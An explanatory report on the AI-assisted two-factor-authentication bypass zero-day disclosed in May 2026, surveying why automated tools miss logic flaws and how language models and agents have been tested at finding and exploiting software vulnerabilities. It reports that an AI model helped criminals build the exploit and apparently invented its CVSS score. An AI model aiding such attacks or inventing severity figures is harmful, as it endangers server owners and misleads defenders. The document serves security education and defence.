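# The two-factor-authentication bypass in the AI-assisted zero-day that Google disclosed in May 2026

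## Passwords, second factors and zero-days

On 11 May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that criminals had a way to get past the second login check in a popular open-source tool for administering servers through a browser. The method worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password, and it relied on a flaw the tool's makers had not known about. The group had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped the criminals find the flaw and build the attack.

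### An ordinary login

Authentication is how a system verifies that the person logging in owns the account. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Glossary* sorts the possible proofs, or factors, into something you know, something you have and something you are. A password is something you know, a phone that produces login codes is something you have, and a fingerprint is something you are. The glossary defines multi-factor authentication as requiring more than one type of factor, so two passwords do not qualify. Two-factor authentication (2FA), the common form, requires a password and then one proof of another type.

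That further proof is often a one-time code from an app. When the user sets up the app, the phone and the server store a shared secret, and each can then calculate the same short number from the secret and the current time. According to Duende Software's *Authentication Flows Overview*, documentation from a vendor of login software, each code lasts 30 seconds and the phone needs no network connection to produce it. A thief who has only the password cannot calculate the number.

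On the server, a 2FA login runs in this order:

1. The user enters a username and password, and the server compares the password with its stored record. If they do not match, the login stops.
2. If they match, the server records that this visitor has proved one factor and still owes another. The visitor is not yet logged in and can reach only the page that asks for the code.
3. The user enters the code, and the server checks it.
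4. Only now does the server grant a full session. It issues a secret value, which the browser sends back with each later request so that the user need not log in again at every click.

The whole arrangement depends on the second step, the record of which factors the visitor still has to provide. It is easy to overlook because the user sees only a new page. gnomesofzurich's *Password and TOTP*, the documentation of a small open-source project, describes a simple version in which each session carries a list of the remaining factors, and its status changes from "Authenticating" to "Authenticated" only after the code has passed. Spring Security, a widely used programming framework, works in a similar way. According to its *Multi-Factor Authentication*, the software attaches a marker to the user's login for each factor proved, and if a required marker is missing, it sends the user to the page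 where they can provide that factor.

### Every route to a session

2FA protects an account only if every route to a full session requires the second step. Besides the main login page, most products have other routes, such as an interface for automated scripts, a password-reset page, a setting that lets a familiar computer skip the code, or an older login page that the developers kept for compatibility. If one of these grants a full session on the password alone, an attacker who has the password can use that route to avoid the code prompt on the main page.

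Security bodies have long treated this as a design rule. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for developers, requires in its verification standard that all login pathways be equally strong, with "no weaker alternatives". MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses includes *Authentication Bypass Using an Alternate Path or Channel*, in which a product requires a login but has another path that does not. *CWE-288*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, CIRCL, gives the standard remedy for that weakness, which is to send all access through a single choke point and check permission every time. Google traced the May 2026 flaw to a hardcoded trust assumption, meaning that a developer had written into the code a fixed belief about who or what can be trusted. It did not place the flaw in MITRE's category.

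In Spring Security, an application that offers both a password login and a one-time-code login will by default accept either one and treat the user as fully logged in. To enforce 2FA, the developer has to add a rule that requires both. That rule can cover the whole application, selected pages, or particular users. All of these are legitimate choices, but the narrower ones leave places where the second step does not apply, and someone has to judge correctly that those places don't need it. The documentation also warns against writing the requirement by hand in every access rule, because this becomes unmanageable once an application has hundreds of them.

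SpyCloud's *Top Takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report*, a security vendor's commentary, points out that 2FA protects only the moment of login. Even if the login has no flaws, an attacker who steals the secret value that keeps a session open never has to enter a 2FA code. Google reported a different problem, an error in the product's own login code.

### What an administrator's account opens

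A web administration tool lets an administrator manage a server, or a service running on it, through a web page. Instead of typing commands into a terminal, the administrator can fill in forms to add and delete user accounts, install software, restart services, edit databases and websites, or change backup schedules. Products differ in how many of these tasks they cover. The tool needs extensive rights over the machine to do any of them, and whoever logs in as administrator gets much of that power.

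An intruder with the same account has the same power and can copy the databases, plant malicious software, create a spare account to return with later, or delete the backups before demanding a ransom. One server may also host the sites of many customers who have never heard of the tool and have no say in how its owner protects it. Because administrators often work remotely, many of these tools are reachable from the open internet, where the login page is the server's main protection against strangers. These accounts are highly sensitive, and OWASP's *Implement Digital Identity*, a checklist for developers, recommends multi-factor authentication for sensitive accounts.

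Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study that pools incident data from almost a hundred contributors, examined offers from "initial access brokers", criminals who obtain access to organisations' systems and sell it. Access through an ordinary account typically cost around $700, and access through an administrator's account around $1,300. Buyers pay more for an administrator's account because it spares them the work of turning limited access into full control. The figures cover organisations' systems in general, not web administration tools specifically.

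### Open source

The makers of open-source software publish its source code, the text that programmers write, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. This helps security because outside researchers can inspect the login code and report mistakes. But attackers can read the same code without leaving a trace in any victim's logs, and they can install a private copy to experiment on for as long as they like.

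However, published code has not necessarily been reviewed. A project may have many users but only a few people who know how its login works, and a mistake there can go unnoticed for years if nobody checks for that kind of flaw. Every copy of the affected versions contains the same flaw, so attackers can use it against many installations of a popular project. Google reported that the criminals in this case were planning a mass exploitation campaign.

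### Exploits, patches and the numbering of flaws

An exploit is code or a procedure that takes advantage of a flaw in software. The one Google found was a Python script. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maker when attackers find or use it, so no patch exists. The name refers to the number of days the maker has had to prepare. Someone who discovers a zero-day and wants it fixed will normally tell the maker privately before disclosing it publicly, to give them time to write a patch. Google did this with the maker of the administration tool.

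A flaw is no longer a zero-day once a patch is available, but organisations that use the software remain at risk until they install it. Verizon measured how quickly organisations fix the flaws that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lists as known to have been exploited, which they have good reason to fix first. Across more than 13,000 organisations, only 26% of the listed flaws found on their systems had been fully fixed in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a complete fix was 43 days. A patch for an open-source product can also help attackers, because anyone can compare the old and new code to see what the developers changed.

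Two public systems identify and rate known flaws. CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, gives each flaw it lists an identifier consisting of the letters CVE, a year and a serial number, so that the software's maker, security firms and administrators know they are discussing the same flaw. Verizon notes that attackers also exploit flaws that have no CVE number. CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates severity from 0 to 10, and scores of 9 and above count as critical. The score is based on a fixed set of questions, including whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, what access they need beforehand and how much harm they can do. Other things being equal, a flaw that can be exploited without an account scores higher than one that requires an account. The score does not measure how likely an attack is. It also means little unless somebody has worked through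 the questions, and Google judged that an AI model had made up the CVSS score in the criminals' script.

### How criminals come by passwords

The flaw matters even though an attacker needs valid credentials to exploit it. The system accepts those credentials no matter who enters them, and criminals have several dependable ways to get other people's.

The simplest way to get a working password is to exploit reuse. Many people use one password on several sites, so when criminals steal one site's password database, they try the same usernames and passwords elsewhere. NIST defines phishing as luring a user, usually by email, to a counterfeit site and tricking them into revealing information that the real site would accept. Attackers now also phish by telephone and text message, sometimes posing as the company's own help desk. In simulated attacks collected by Verizon, the median success rate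 was 1.4% for email and about 2% for phone-based approaches, although the phone figure is based on only 35 campaigns. Even a low rate is enough for an attacker who can send thousands of messages.

Attackers also use infostealers, malware that copies the passwords saved in a browser. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing research by the security company Ontinue, reported that their use had risen significantly. Many of the passwords obtained by these methods are sold, and the buyer need not know how the seller got them. Credential leaks are also routine. Small organisations in one of Verizon's datasets had a median of seven in a year, and larger ones had around 20.

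Verizon's main dataset holds more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from November 2024 to October 2025. Attackers abused credentials at some point in 39% of the breaches Verizon could analyse for this purpose, more than any other method it tracked. As the first step of a breach, credential abuse accounted for only 13%, compared with 31% for the exploitation of software flaws. That 13% was down from 22% the previous year, partly because Verizon began to track deception by live conversation separately. Without that change, the figure would have been 16%. SecurityWeek reported the same order in data from the incident-response firm Mandiant, with exploits at 32% of initial infections and stolen credentials at 9%.

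The attack that Google described needed both a stolen password and a software flaw, although statistics of this kind can make the two look like competing threats. 2FA is designed to protect accounts when passwords leak, so a flaw that bypasses the second step leaves every affected account protected only by its password.

### Language models and code

A language model is an AI system trained on text and code, and it can read, explain and write both. In training, a computer repeatedly gives the model a passage, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, of which there may be many billions, to improve the prediction. After training on an enormous body of writing, the model can continue, summarise or answer questions about text it was not trained on. Developers then train it further to follow instructions. The training material includes a great deal of published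 software, along with manuals and discussions of the software's faults, so the model learns common ways of building a login page as well as the grammar of programming languages.

Giving a model code to read takes no special equipment. A user can paste a file into a chat window and ask what it does, or whether it matches its comments. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so for a large program developers connect it to tools that open files, search them and run tests. The model then chooses what to look at next based on what it has found, and this setup is usually called an agent. Programmers use models in these ways daily, sometimes against their employers' wishes. Verizon found that source code was the most common type of data employees sent to outside AI services in breach of company policy. Open-source code is already public, so permission is rarely an issue.

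A model's answer is a prediction, and it can be fluent but wrong. The model may describe a function that does not exist or report a flaw that isn't real, which security researchers call a false positive. A person or another program has to test the claim against the running software. But a model can use the code's names, comments and structure to infer what the code is meant to do. Fuzzers, which run a program on many generated inputs, mostly look for crashes, and static analysis, which examines code without running it, mostly looks for known patterns.

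## Before 2023: why automated tools missed logic errors

Long before language models could read code, fuzzers and static analysis were the standard automated ways to find software flaws. Both work best on flaws that look alike in every program. In a logic error, the code runs as written but follows the wrong rule, and the right rule differs from one program to the next. A tool can detect the error only if it has the right rule to check the code against.

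### How a fuzzer works

A fuzzer usually starts with a few valid inputs to a program, such as picture files for an image viewer. It copies one, changes the copy by flipping some bits or cutting out a block, and runs the program on the result. If the program crashes or hangs, the fuzzer saves that input for a person to study. Otherwise it makes another copy and tries again, often many times a second for days.

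Random changes alone rarely get far, because most programs reject badly formed input at the first check. Many fuzzers therefore record which code each input causes to run. When an input reaches code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer keeps it and uses it as the basis for further changes. Over many rounds the inputs get deeper into the program, although the fuzzer has no information about what the program is for.

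Crashes reveal only some memory mistakes, because many do no visible damage at the time. To catch more of them, developers can build the program with extra checks called sanitizers, which stop it as soon as it reads or writes memory that it should not touch.

### How static analysis works

The simplest static analysis is pattern matching. The tool has a list of constructions that programmers have learned to distrust, such as a function that copies text without checking whether it fits, and reports each place the code uses one.

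A more elaborate form traces data through the program. *Toward Automated Detection of Logic Vulnerabilities in Web Applications* (Felmetsger, Cavedon and colleagues, 2010) describes the three lists it requires. The first contains sources, the functions that read input from outside, such as text typed into a form. The second contains sinks, the functions that do something security-sensitive, such as sending a command to the database. The third contains the functions that check data for malicious content. The tool then looks for any route from a source to a sink that doesn't pass through a check.

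Static analysis can find SQL injection this way. In SQL injection, a visitor types database commands into a form and the program passes them to the database. The lists depend on the programming language and its libraries, not on the purpose of the application, so the same lists work for an online shop and a hospital's booking system.

### A login that wrongly succeeds

A test oracle is whatever a testing tool uses to identify a wrong result. For a fuzzer, it is a crash or a sanitizer's alarm. For a tool that traces data, it is an unchecked path from source to sink. Google later named the same two targets, sinks and crashes, when explaining why such tools miss flaws like the one it disclosed in 2026.

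Suppose a server wrongly lets someone in after checking only the password. It creates a session and sends the next page, just as it would for a user who had also entered a one-time code. Nothing crashes. The program may also handle the username and password safely on their way to the usual comparison, leaving no dangerous data flow. Only someone who knows that this user still had to enter a code could tell that the server should not have created the session.

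A developer can turn that knowledge into an oracle by writing a test that logs in with a password, omits the two-factor code and fails if the product still returns a protected page. Such tests are useful, but each covers one route into the product, and the developer has to think of that route first.

### How MITRE and OWASP describe the class

The official term closest to "logic error" is "business logic error". The *Business Logic Errors* entry in MITRE's public catalogue of weaknesses uses the term for problems that people can't distinguish from legitimate behaviour unless they know the field or its rules. According to the entry, automatic code analysis may miss them because the operations involved "do not produce clear errors or undefined behavior at the code level".

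MITRE's entry for business logic errors is a category, and MITRE prohibits analysts from assigning it to real flaws. They must use more specific weaknesses, such as the category's eight members. One member covers weak password recovery, another covers actions that should happen only once, and a third, on workflows, covers products that do not make users complete steps in the required order. MITRE also notes that researchers have paid too little attention to classifying business logic errors, many of which are instances of familiar weaknesses such as faulty access control.

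OWASP has used the term in two incompatible ways. *Business logic vulnerability* reserves it for legitimate features that someone can use to harm an organisation, for example when no person reviews transactions above $2,000. It treats authentication problems separately and criticises the use of the label for anything a scanner cannot find. Yet *Testing for business logic*, part of an archived OWASP guide for testers, opens with an authentication problem in which a user might skip from the first step of a three-step login straight to the third. It says that vulnerability scanners cannot detect this type of flaw and that testing for it "remains a manual art".

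A missing second login check would therefore be a business logic flaw in OWASP's testing guide but not under its definition of the term. It is a logic error in the broader sense, and Google called the 2026 flaw a "semantic logic flaw", which is a broader phrase.

### Heartbleed and "goto fail"

Two famous flaws from 2014, both since patched, show the difference between a memory error and a skipped check. Both were in software for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections and lets a browser verify which site it has reached.

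Heartbleed (CVE-2014-0160) was a flaw in OpenSSL, an open-source library that a great many web servers used. TLS lets one computer check that its connection to another is still alive by sending a short "heartbeat" message and asking for the same content back. The message includes a number giving its length, which OpenSSL did not compare with the amount of data that had arrived. If the number was too large, the server sent back the content followed by whatever lay next to it in memory, which could include passwords or encryption keys.

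The server normally kept running after such a request, so a fuzzer that waited for a crash could miss the flaw. A sanitizer stops the program at the first read beyond the end of the message. The rule that a program must not read outside the memory it has reserved for the purpose applies to all software, so a tool can enforce it without any information about heartbeats.

Apple's "goto fail" bug had a different cause, a duplicated line of code. ImperialViolet's *Apple's SSL/TLS bug* (2014), a blog post by the engineer Adam Langley, explained it the day after Apple released a fix for its phones. When a device connects to a site, the server may send a temporary key with a signature proving that the key comes from the holder of the site's certificate. Apple's code checked the signature in a series of steps, each followed by an instruction to jump to the end if the step had failed. One of those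 jump instructions appeared twice in a row, and the second copy ran even when the step had succeeded, so the program left the function before it had checked the signature. The function reported success because the last step it ran had succeeded.

An impostor could send a site's genuine certificate, sign the temporary key with the wrong private key or not sign it at all, and still pass. The device accepted a connection it should have refused, much as a faulty login accepts a user it should reject, and it did so without crashing or misusing its memory.

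In this case, however, the extra jump made the rest of the checking code unreachable, meaning that no input could ever make it run. An analyser can find many cases of unreachable code with no information about certificates. Langley reduced the mistake to a few lines and compiled them with GCC and Clang, two widely used compilers, using the setting that is supposed to turn on all warnings. Neither compiler gave a warning. Clang had an option that warned about unreachable code, but the "all warnings" setting did not include it. Langley suggested that this was perhaps because the option would raise too many false positives on real programs. Arm, the chip designer, found that its own compiler did warn about a similar example.

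The boundary between flaws that tools can and cannot find is blurred. An analyser could have caught "goto fail" because the error happened to make some of the code unreachable. If the programmer had instead written a well-formed condition that skipped the signature check for certain servers, all the code would have been reachable and the analyser would not have given that warning.

Langley also built an oracle for the flaw, a test site that sent correct certificates but signed with an unrelated key. Any device that could load the page had the bug. The test worked because Langley knew the connection should fail. According to the ImperialViolet post, testing for this in advance would have been harder because the tester would have needed a separate TLS program with many options for sending invalid messages.

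### A guard with a standing order

The same difference appears outside software. The following example is an invented illustration, not a reconstruction of the 2026 flaw.

An office building's rules require everyone who enters to show a pass and key in a code. A former manager also gave the guard at the door a standing order to wave through anyone who arrives on the company shuttle. At the time, only staff who had already passed both checks at another site could board. The shuttle now takes members of the public as well, but nobody has withdrawn the order.

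A fuzzer sends a program thousands of malformed inputs and watches for crashes or hangs. Some of these inputs might gain access through a path that skips the authentication check. Because the program keeps running normally, the fuzzer does not flag them.

A pattern-matching tool checks code against a list of faults common to all programs, such as insecure settings and encryption algorithms known to be weak. The logic error behind a two-factor-authentication bypass can look much like the program's other instructions and match nothing on the list. A pattern broad enough to catch it would also flag all the harmless instructions of the same kind.

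Someone who read both the rule book and the guard's orders would notice that the orders contain an exception to the rule book's "everyone". The reader still could not be sure that the exception was a mistake, because the owners might have approved it and forgotten to update the book. The reader would have to ask the owners, and then take the shuttle to see whether the guard follows the order.

### Web scanners and the missing rule

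For websites, the nearest equivalent of a fuzzer is a vulnerability scanner. *Why Johnny Can't Pentest* (Doupé, Cova and Vigna, 2010) describes a typical scanner as having three parts. A crawler follows links and lists the forms and other places that accept input, an attack module sends them values likely to trigger a vulnerability, and an analysis module examines the replies. The analysis module contains the oracle. For example, if a reply contains a database error message, the scanner flags a possible SQL injection vulnerability.

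To find out what such scanners miss, the researchers built a realistic photo-sharing site and planted 16 flaws in it. They tested 11 scanners, eight of them commercial, ranging in price from free to tens of thousands of dollars. Each scanner ran in three modes: with only the site's address, with a valid login as well, and after a person had guided it through the vulnerable pages. All 11 scanners missed the same eight flaws in every mode. A group of students with average security skills found all but one of the 16.

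One of the planted flaws was an administrator account with "admin" as both username and password. A scanner called NTOSpider logged in with that combination but did not report a problem. It apparently failed to detect that the login had succeeded, even though the site responded differently to this attempt than to all the others. No scanner identified which pages were supposed to require a login, so none reported that strangers could open members' profiles. They also all missed that a customer could apply a discount coupon repeatedly until the price fell to zero.

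Missing rules do not explain all eight failures, because some scanners never reached the flaw. None could upload a picture until a person had shown it how, and only five created an account. False positives were also a problem. One scanner, Webinspect, produced between 215 and 317, depending on the mode, partly because it reported ordinary links as leaked file locations.

The results come from a single site and from products of around 2009, so the exact counts are weak evidence of how later scanners perform. Doupé and colleagues measured the gap but proposed no way to close it. They concluded that detecting logic flaws automatically needed more research.

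### Inferring the rule from the code

Some researchers had already tried to give tools the missing rules. In 2001 Engler, Chen and colleagues argued in *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* that the biggest obstacle to finding many bugs was knowing which rules to check. The thousands of developers on a project such as the Linux operating system follow conventions that hardly anyone has written down. The researchers inferred these conventions from the code and looked for places that broke them.

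Their method treats code as evidence of what its programmer believed. Some of these beliefs can be inferred with certainty. A programmer who uses the data at a memory address must believe that the address is valid. If the code has just tested for an invalid address and then uses it anyway, the test and the use imply contradictory beliefs, and at least one is an error. The tool can report the contradiction without determining which belief is correct.

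Other beliefs are only probable. If the code almost always locks a piece of data before changing it, the lock is probably compulsory, and the few exceptions are probably errors. To rank these suspects, the researchers used a standard statistic:

z = (e/n − p) / √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here n is the number of places where the supposed rule could apply, e is the number where the code follows it, and p is the ratio of e to n that the researchers expect, typically 0.9. A rule followed in 999 of 1,000 places scores about 10.4, one followed in 99 of 100 scores 3, and one followed in one of two scores about −1.9. A person inspects the exceptions to the highest-scoring rules first and stops when too many are false positives.

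The method found hundreds of errors in the operating systems Linux and OpenBSD. One check looked for contradictory assumptions about invalid addresses in Linux and found 205 bugs, with 40 false positives. Another looked for memory addresses supplied by ordinary programs that the code handled as dangerous in one place and as safe in another. An operating system must not use such addresses directly, because a malicious program could exploit this to take control of the machine. This check found 35 security holes, with 19 false positives.

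Even so, the tool could infer only rules that fitted a template someone had written, such as "a must be paired with b". Engler and colleagues listed "does this security check protect that operation?" as a possible template, but their case studies dealt with memory, locks and the handling of failures. The method also needs either a contradiction or a clear majority. If a program decides in only one place whether to ask for a second factor, there is no majority to compare that decision with.

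Felmetsger and colleagues applied a similar idea to web applications, whose rules vary more. Web applications almost never had requirements or design documents from which to take the rules, so the researchers' tool, Waler, began by recording an application during normal use. It then derived statements that were true throughout the recordings, for example that the user was an administrator whenever a certain page ran. Finally, it searched the code for paths on which such a statement could be false.

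Many of these statements were coincidences. If only one person had used a page during the recording, the tool might infer that the page was for that person alone. Waler therefore reported a violation only if the code explicitly enforced the statement on at least one path but not on another. It made an exception for statements that matched a user's session with database records, such as "the author of this post is the person editing it", and reported violations of those even if the code never checked them.

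The researchers tried Waler on four real applications and on eight message boards that students had written for a course. They reported 18 previously unknown flaws in the students' work and 29 in the real applications, though the rows of their results for the real applications add up to 30. Waler also produced eight false positives in total. In one personnel system, 14 pages were open to visitors who had not logged in. Most of those pages checked for a login and sent them to the login page, but then continued processing the request. In an online shop, four of the 45 administrative pages checked that the visitor had logged in but not that the visitor was an administrator.

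These were real access-control errors, and Waler found them without anyone writing down the rules. But it took more than three days to analyse the shop's code, which was about 21,000 lines long. It also handled only one type of Java application, and a person had to use each application in the intended way before the analysis could start.

Waler's most revealing failure was on a message board called JaCoB, where it reported no flaws. The researchers then examined the code themselves and found that the login asked for a username and password but never checked the password. Waler could not detect this because it learned the rules from the application's own behaviour. Since no path through the code checked the password, Waler had no way to learn that the check was required.

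Four years later, *Toward Black-Box Detection of Logic Flaws in Web Applications* (Pellegrino and Balzarotti, 2014) presented a method that did not use an application's source code. It derived patterns of behaviour from a few recordings of the network traffic between users and the application, then generated tests based on common attacks. The method found 10 previously unknown logic flaws in seven online shopping applications, but the researchers had to supply the attack patterns themselves.

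## 2023 to April 2026: language models start to find logic errors

### Big Sleep and SQLite

In early October 2024, Google researchers reported a flaw that an AI agent called Big Sleep had found in SQLite, a database engine built into many other programs. SQLite's developers fixed it the same day. Google had built the agent around its language model Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to the software developer Willison (2024). According to Google's announcement, which the forum user skybrian quoted in *Project Zero*, the flaw had not yet reached an official release, so it never affected SQLite's users.

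John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, later called this period the "watershed moment", when Google "proved this was possible". CyberScoop quoted him in its article on the May 2026 disclosure, *Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it*, and linked the remark to Big Sleep's find.

But the SQLite flaw was a memory error called a stack buffer underflow, meaning the program could access memory just before the start of a block it had set aside for temporary data. Heartbleed was a similar error that let a program read past the end of a block. A crash or a sanitizer can confirm such errors without anyone having to decide what the program was meant to do.

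The researchers also gave Big Sleep a starting point. They had it look for variants of a flaw that developers had already patched, because attackers kept exploiting variants that fuzzers had missed. In the blog post *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, Hasnain quoted the team's statement that the work was "highly experimental" and that a fuzzer written specifically for the target would probably do at least as well. A single success also doesn't show how often the agent failed or raised a false alarm.

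Still, it was better than what researchers had measured a year earlier. Pujar, Pearce and colleagues (2023) tested eight leading models on 228 code scenarios and found that their answers changed from run to run and their reasoning was often wrong. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Detecting Security Vulnerabilities* (2023) tested models on five collections of Java and C/C++ code and found only "modest effectiveness" in every model, including GPT-4.

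### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a much larger test called the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition for systems that find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. Organisers planted flaws in real projects for the systems to find. DARPA (2024) reported that at the semifinal in August 2024, the systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15 of them. They also found one real bug, again in SQLite.

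The final followed a year later. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) used the competition's own records to analyse it in *SoK*. The lead author works at Georgia Tech, which supplied members of the winning team. Seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours, each with $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language-model use. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, 40 in C programs and 23 in Java programs. They had written most of them by hand, imitating older flaws, so that the models could not rely on memorised ones.

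Together the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%, up from 37% at the semifinal, and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. These figures come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA first reported 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number, so some early accounts give a lower success rate.

To prove it had found a flaw, a system had to submit an input that made the program crash or behave abnormally in some other detectable way. The input had to go through entry points that developers had written for fuzzers. The planted flaws included memory errors as well as flaws that let an attacker run commands or reach forbidden files. A login that wrongly succeeds would not be detected this way, so the contest did not measure whether a system could find that kind of flaw.

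Zhang and colleagues also ran an ordinary fuzzer, without a language model, on the same 63 flaws. It found 34: 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java. The competitors found 22 flaws that this fuzzer missed, 14 of them in Java, and the researchers mainly credit the language models. The models' exact contribution is hard to measure because every finalist combined them with fuzzers and other tools, and the logs rarely record which part found a given flaw.

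One task did require judgement. The organisers sent the systems 13 reports of the kind that static analysis produces, eight valid and five invalid, and the systems had to tell them apart. A correct answer earned at most one point, compared with six for a patch, partly because the organisers considered such verdicts semi-subjective. Teams lost points for wrong submissions of any kind. The team from the company Theori finished third but would have come second without its penalty for inaccuracy.

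### Semgrep's test on real web applications

In September 2025, Semgrep, a company that sells static analysis tools, published a test much closer to the login problem. *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) covered 11 open-source Python web applications totaling more than 800,000 lines of code. Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code running Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's Codex running o4-mini, each searched the source code for six classes of flaw.

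Two of the classes depend on rules about who may do what. An authentication bypass lets someone in without the proper login. An insecure direct object reference lets one user open another user's records, typically by changing an identifier in a request. The other four mostly involve the unsafe data flows that static analysis traces. One is SQL injection, and the other three are:

- Path traversal lets a request reach files outside the intended folder.
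- Server-side request forgery makes the server send requests on an attacker's behalf.
- Cross-site scripting runs an attacker's script in another visitor's browser.

The agents produced 445 reports. Semgrep's researchers reviewed every one by hand and tested most of them against the running software, especially those in the two access classes.

| Class of flaw | Claude Code: correct | Claude Code: wrong | Codex: correct | Codex: wrong |
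|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication bypass | 6 | 52 | 5 | 32 |
| Insecure direct object reference | 13 | 46 | 0 | 5 |
| Path traversal | 5 | 31 | 8 | 9 |
| SQL injection | 2 | 36 | 0 | 5 |
| Server-side request forgery | 8 | 57 | 8 | 15 |
| Cross-site scripting | 12 | 62 | 0 | 28 |
| Total | 46 | 284 | 21 | 94 |

The agents found real flaws in popular software, about 20 of them high-severity. But 86% of Claude Code's reports and 82% of Codex's were false positives.

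Semgrep concluded that the models were good at understanding context and bad at following data through a program. The idea spread among practitioners. Slides from OWASP's Los Angeles chapter (OWASP LA, 2026) cite Semgrep's test to support the claim that AI models detect logic flaws better than data-flow flaws.

The numbers support this claim only weakly. It rests on Claude Code's reports of insecure direct object references, its best class, in which 13 of 59 reports were correct. Ten of those 13 came from one application, where every report of this class was correct. In the other ten applications, only three of 49 were correct. Codex got none right in this class. For authentication bypasses, the class closest to the flaw that Google disclosed in 2026, about one in ten of Claude Code's reports and about one in seven of Codex's were correct. SQL injection was the only class in which Claude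 Code did worse than it did on authentication bypasses.

Many of the agents' reports of missing permission checks also turned out to be false when the researchers tested the running application. The reports were convincing and even proposed sensible fixes, modelled on checks elsewhere in the code.

Results also varied between runs. Semgrep ran the same search for insecure direct object references three times on each of three applications. In one application the agent reported three findings, then six, then 11, and the lists only partly overlapped. Semgrep attributes the variation to the agent having to summarise what it has read of a large program, which loses details such as function names. A single run that found nothing was therefore weak evidence that an application had no flaws. Semgrep also could not say how many flaws the agents had missed, since nobody knows the full number in a real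 application.

Semgrep sells a product that traces data, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that models do this poorly. However, it published its counts, which also include real access-control errors that the agents found in code people were using.

### Academic tests

Meanwhile, universities and other research groups were measuring whether agents could attack websites. *CVE-Bench* (2025) tested agents on isolated copies of real web applications with publicly known flaws, including online shops and mail servers. An automatic grader checked whether the agent had achieved any of eight standard kinds of attack. In the "zero-day" setting, the agent receives no description of the flaw, although the flaw is public.

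*CyberEvolver* (2026), a later paper, collected the scores. In March 2025 the best agents succeeded on 8% to 10% of tasks in that setting. In February 2026 OpenAI reported 90% for its GPT-5.3-Codex model, without access to the source code, on 34 of the 40 tasks. The two figures are not strictly comparable. Other researchers had found problems in the test's original design, and success rates fell by 10% once they closed one loophole. Known flaws may also have appeared in a model's training data. These problems are still too small to account for a rise from 10% to 90%. Models became better at breaking into web applications in general, but the combined score does not show how often they got in through a logic error.

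A set of 104 small web challenges from the company XBOW was more relevant to logic errors. According to *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (2025), the challenges include realistic logins and complex business logic, and an agent gets credit only if its attack works. That paper introduced MAPTA, a system that runs on OpenAI's GPT-5. *AWE* (2026) introduced a more specialised system, also called AWE, and found that it solved 51.9% of the challenges, compared with 76.9% for MAPTA, but was far faster and cheaper.

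Requiring a working attack removes false positives from the score, so these percentages cannot be compared with Semgrep's. The challenges are also tiny. By Semgrep's count, the 45 written in Python average fewer than 98 lines of code, while the applications in its own test averaged more than 70,000. A model can read a 98-line program all at once, including any exception to the login rule.

*BACFuzz* (2025) gave the language model a narrower job. The paper presented a fuzzer for access-control errors in web applications written in PHP and tested it on 20 of them. The model helps work out which parts of a request matter, and the fuzzer changes those parts and sends the request again. The tool looks for users reaching data that is not theirs or performing actions reserved for others. Its designers specified these two kinds of error in advance, much as earlier researchers supplied templates or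 attack patterns, so the model did not have to infer from the code what the application's owners intended.

*Towards Secure Logging* (2026) examined how well models notice that a required step is missing. It used code unrelated to logins, the instructions that write a program's activity to a log. Models were good at spotting sensitive information written openly to the log but poor at spotting that a program had failed to mask data properly, which requires knowing that the data should have been masked. Their accuracy on those masking flaws was often below 20%. Across categories of flaw, average accuracy ranged from 12.9% to 52.5%. Accuracy tended to improve when the researchers told the model what kind of problem to look for, and with that hint DeepSeek-V3 reached 85.7% in one category.

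Language models have also been tested on repairing code already known to be flawed. *On the Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Vulnerability Repair* (2025) counted a fix only if it exactly matched the developers' own. The models fixed 93 of 129 cases of improper authentication but only seven of 33 cases of incorrect authorisation, meaning errors in the rules on what a logged-in user may do. They fixed none of the four cases in which the authorisation check was missing. Exact matching can reject a different fix that may be just as good, and four cases are too few to support much of a conclusion. Older and smaller models also fixed 82 of the 129 authentication cases, so many of those may have been easy. Still, the gap is consistent with Google Threat Intelligence Group's acknowledgement in May 2026 that leading models struggle with complex authorisation logic in large organisations'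 software.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a language model, Claude Mythos Preview, and at first released it only to selected companies and open-source developers. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published a long technical account the same day, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. The account is Anthropic's description of its own product, and the company sells access to its models.

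The model had each project's source code and a running copy of the software on a machine cut off from the internet, so it could test a suspected flaw before reporting it. A second copy of the model then reviewed each report to filter out trivial ones, and human contractors checked the most serious ones before Anthropic sent them to the software's maintainers.

Most of the account concerns memory errors, partly because they are easy to verify. Anthropic had used an earlier model, Opus 4.6, to search the Firefox browser for bugs, with a sanitizer to filter out false positives. All 112 bugs it sent to Mozilla were real.

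One of the new finds falls between a memory error and a logic error. FFmpeg, a widely used library for processing video, divides each frame into numbered slices and keeps a table of which slice owns which part of the picture. One number in the table meant "no owner". The developers had assumed that no real slice would have that number, which is true of normal video, but nothing in the code prevented it. A specially made file could therefore cause the program to write outside its memory. Fuzzers and human reviewers had missed the error since 2010. To find it, the model had to identify the unenforced assumption, but a crash could then confirm the error.

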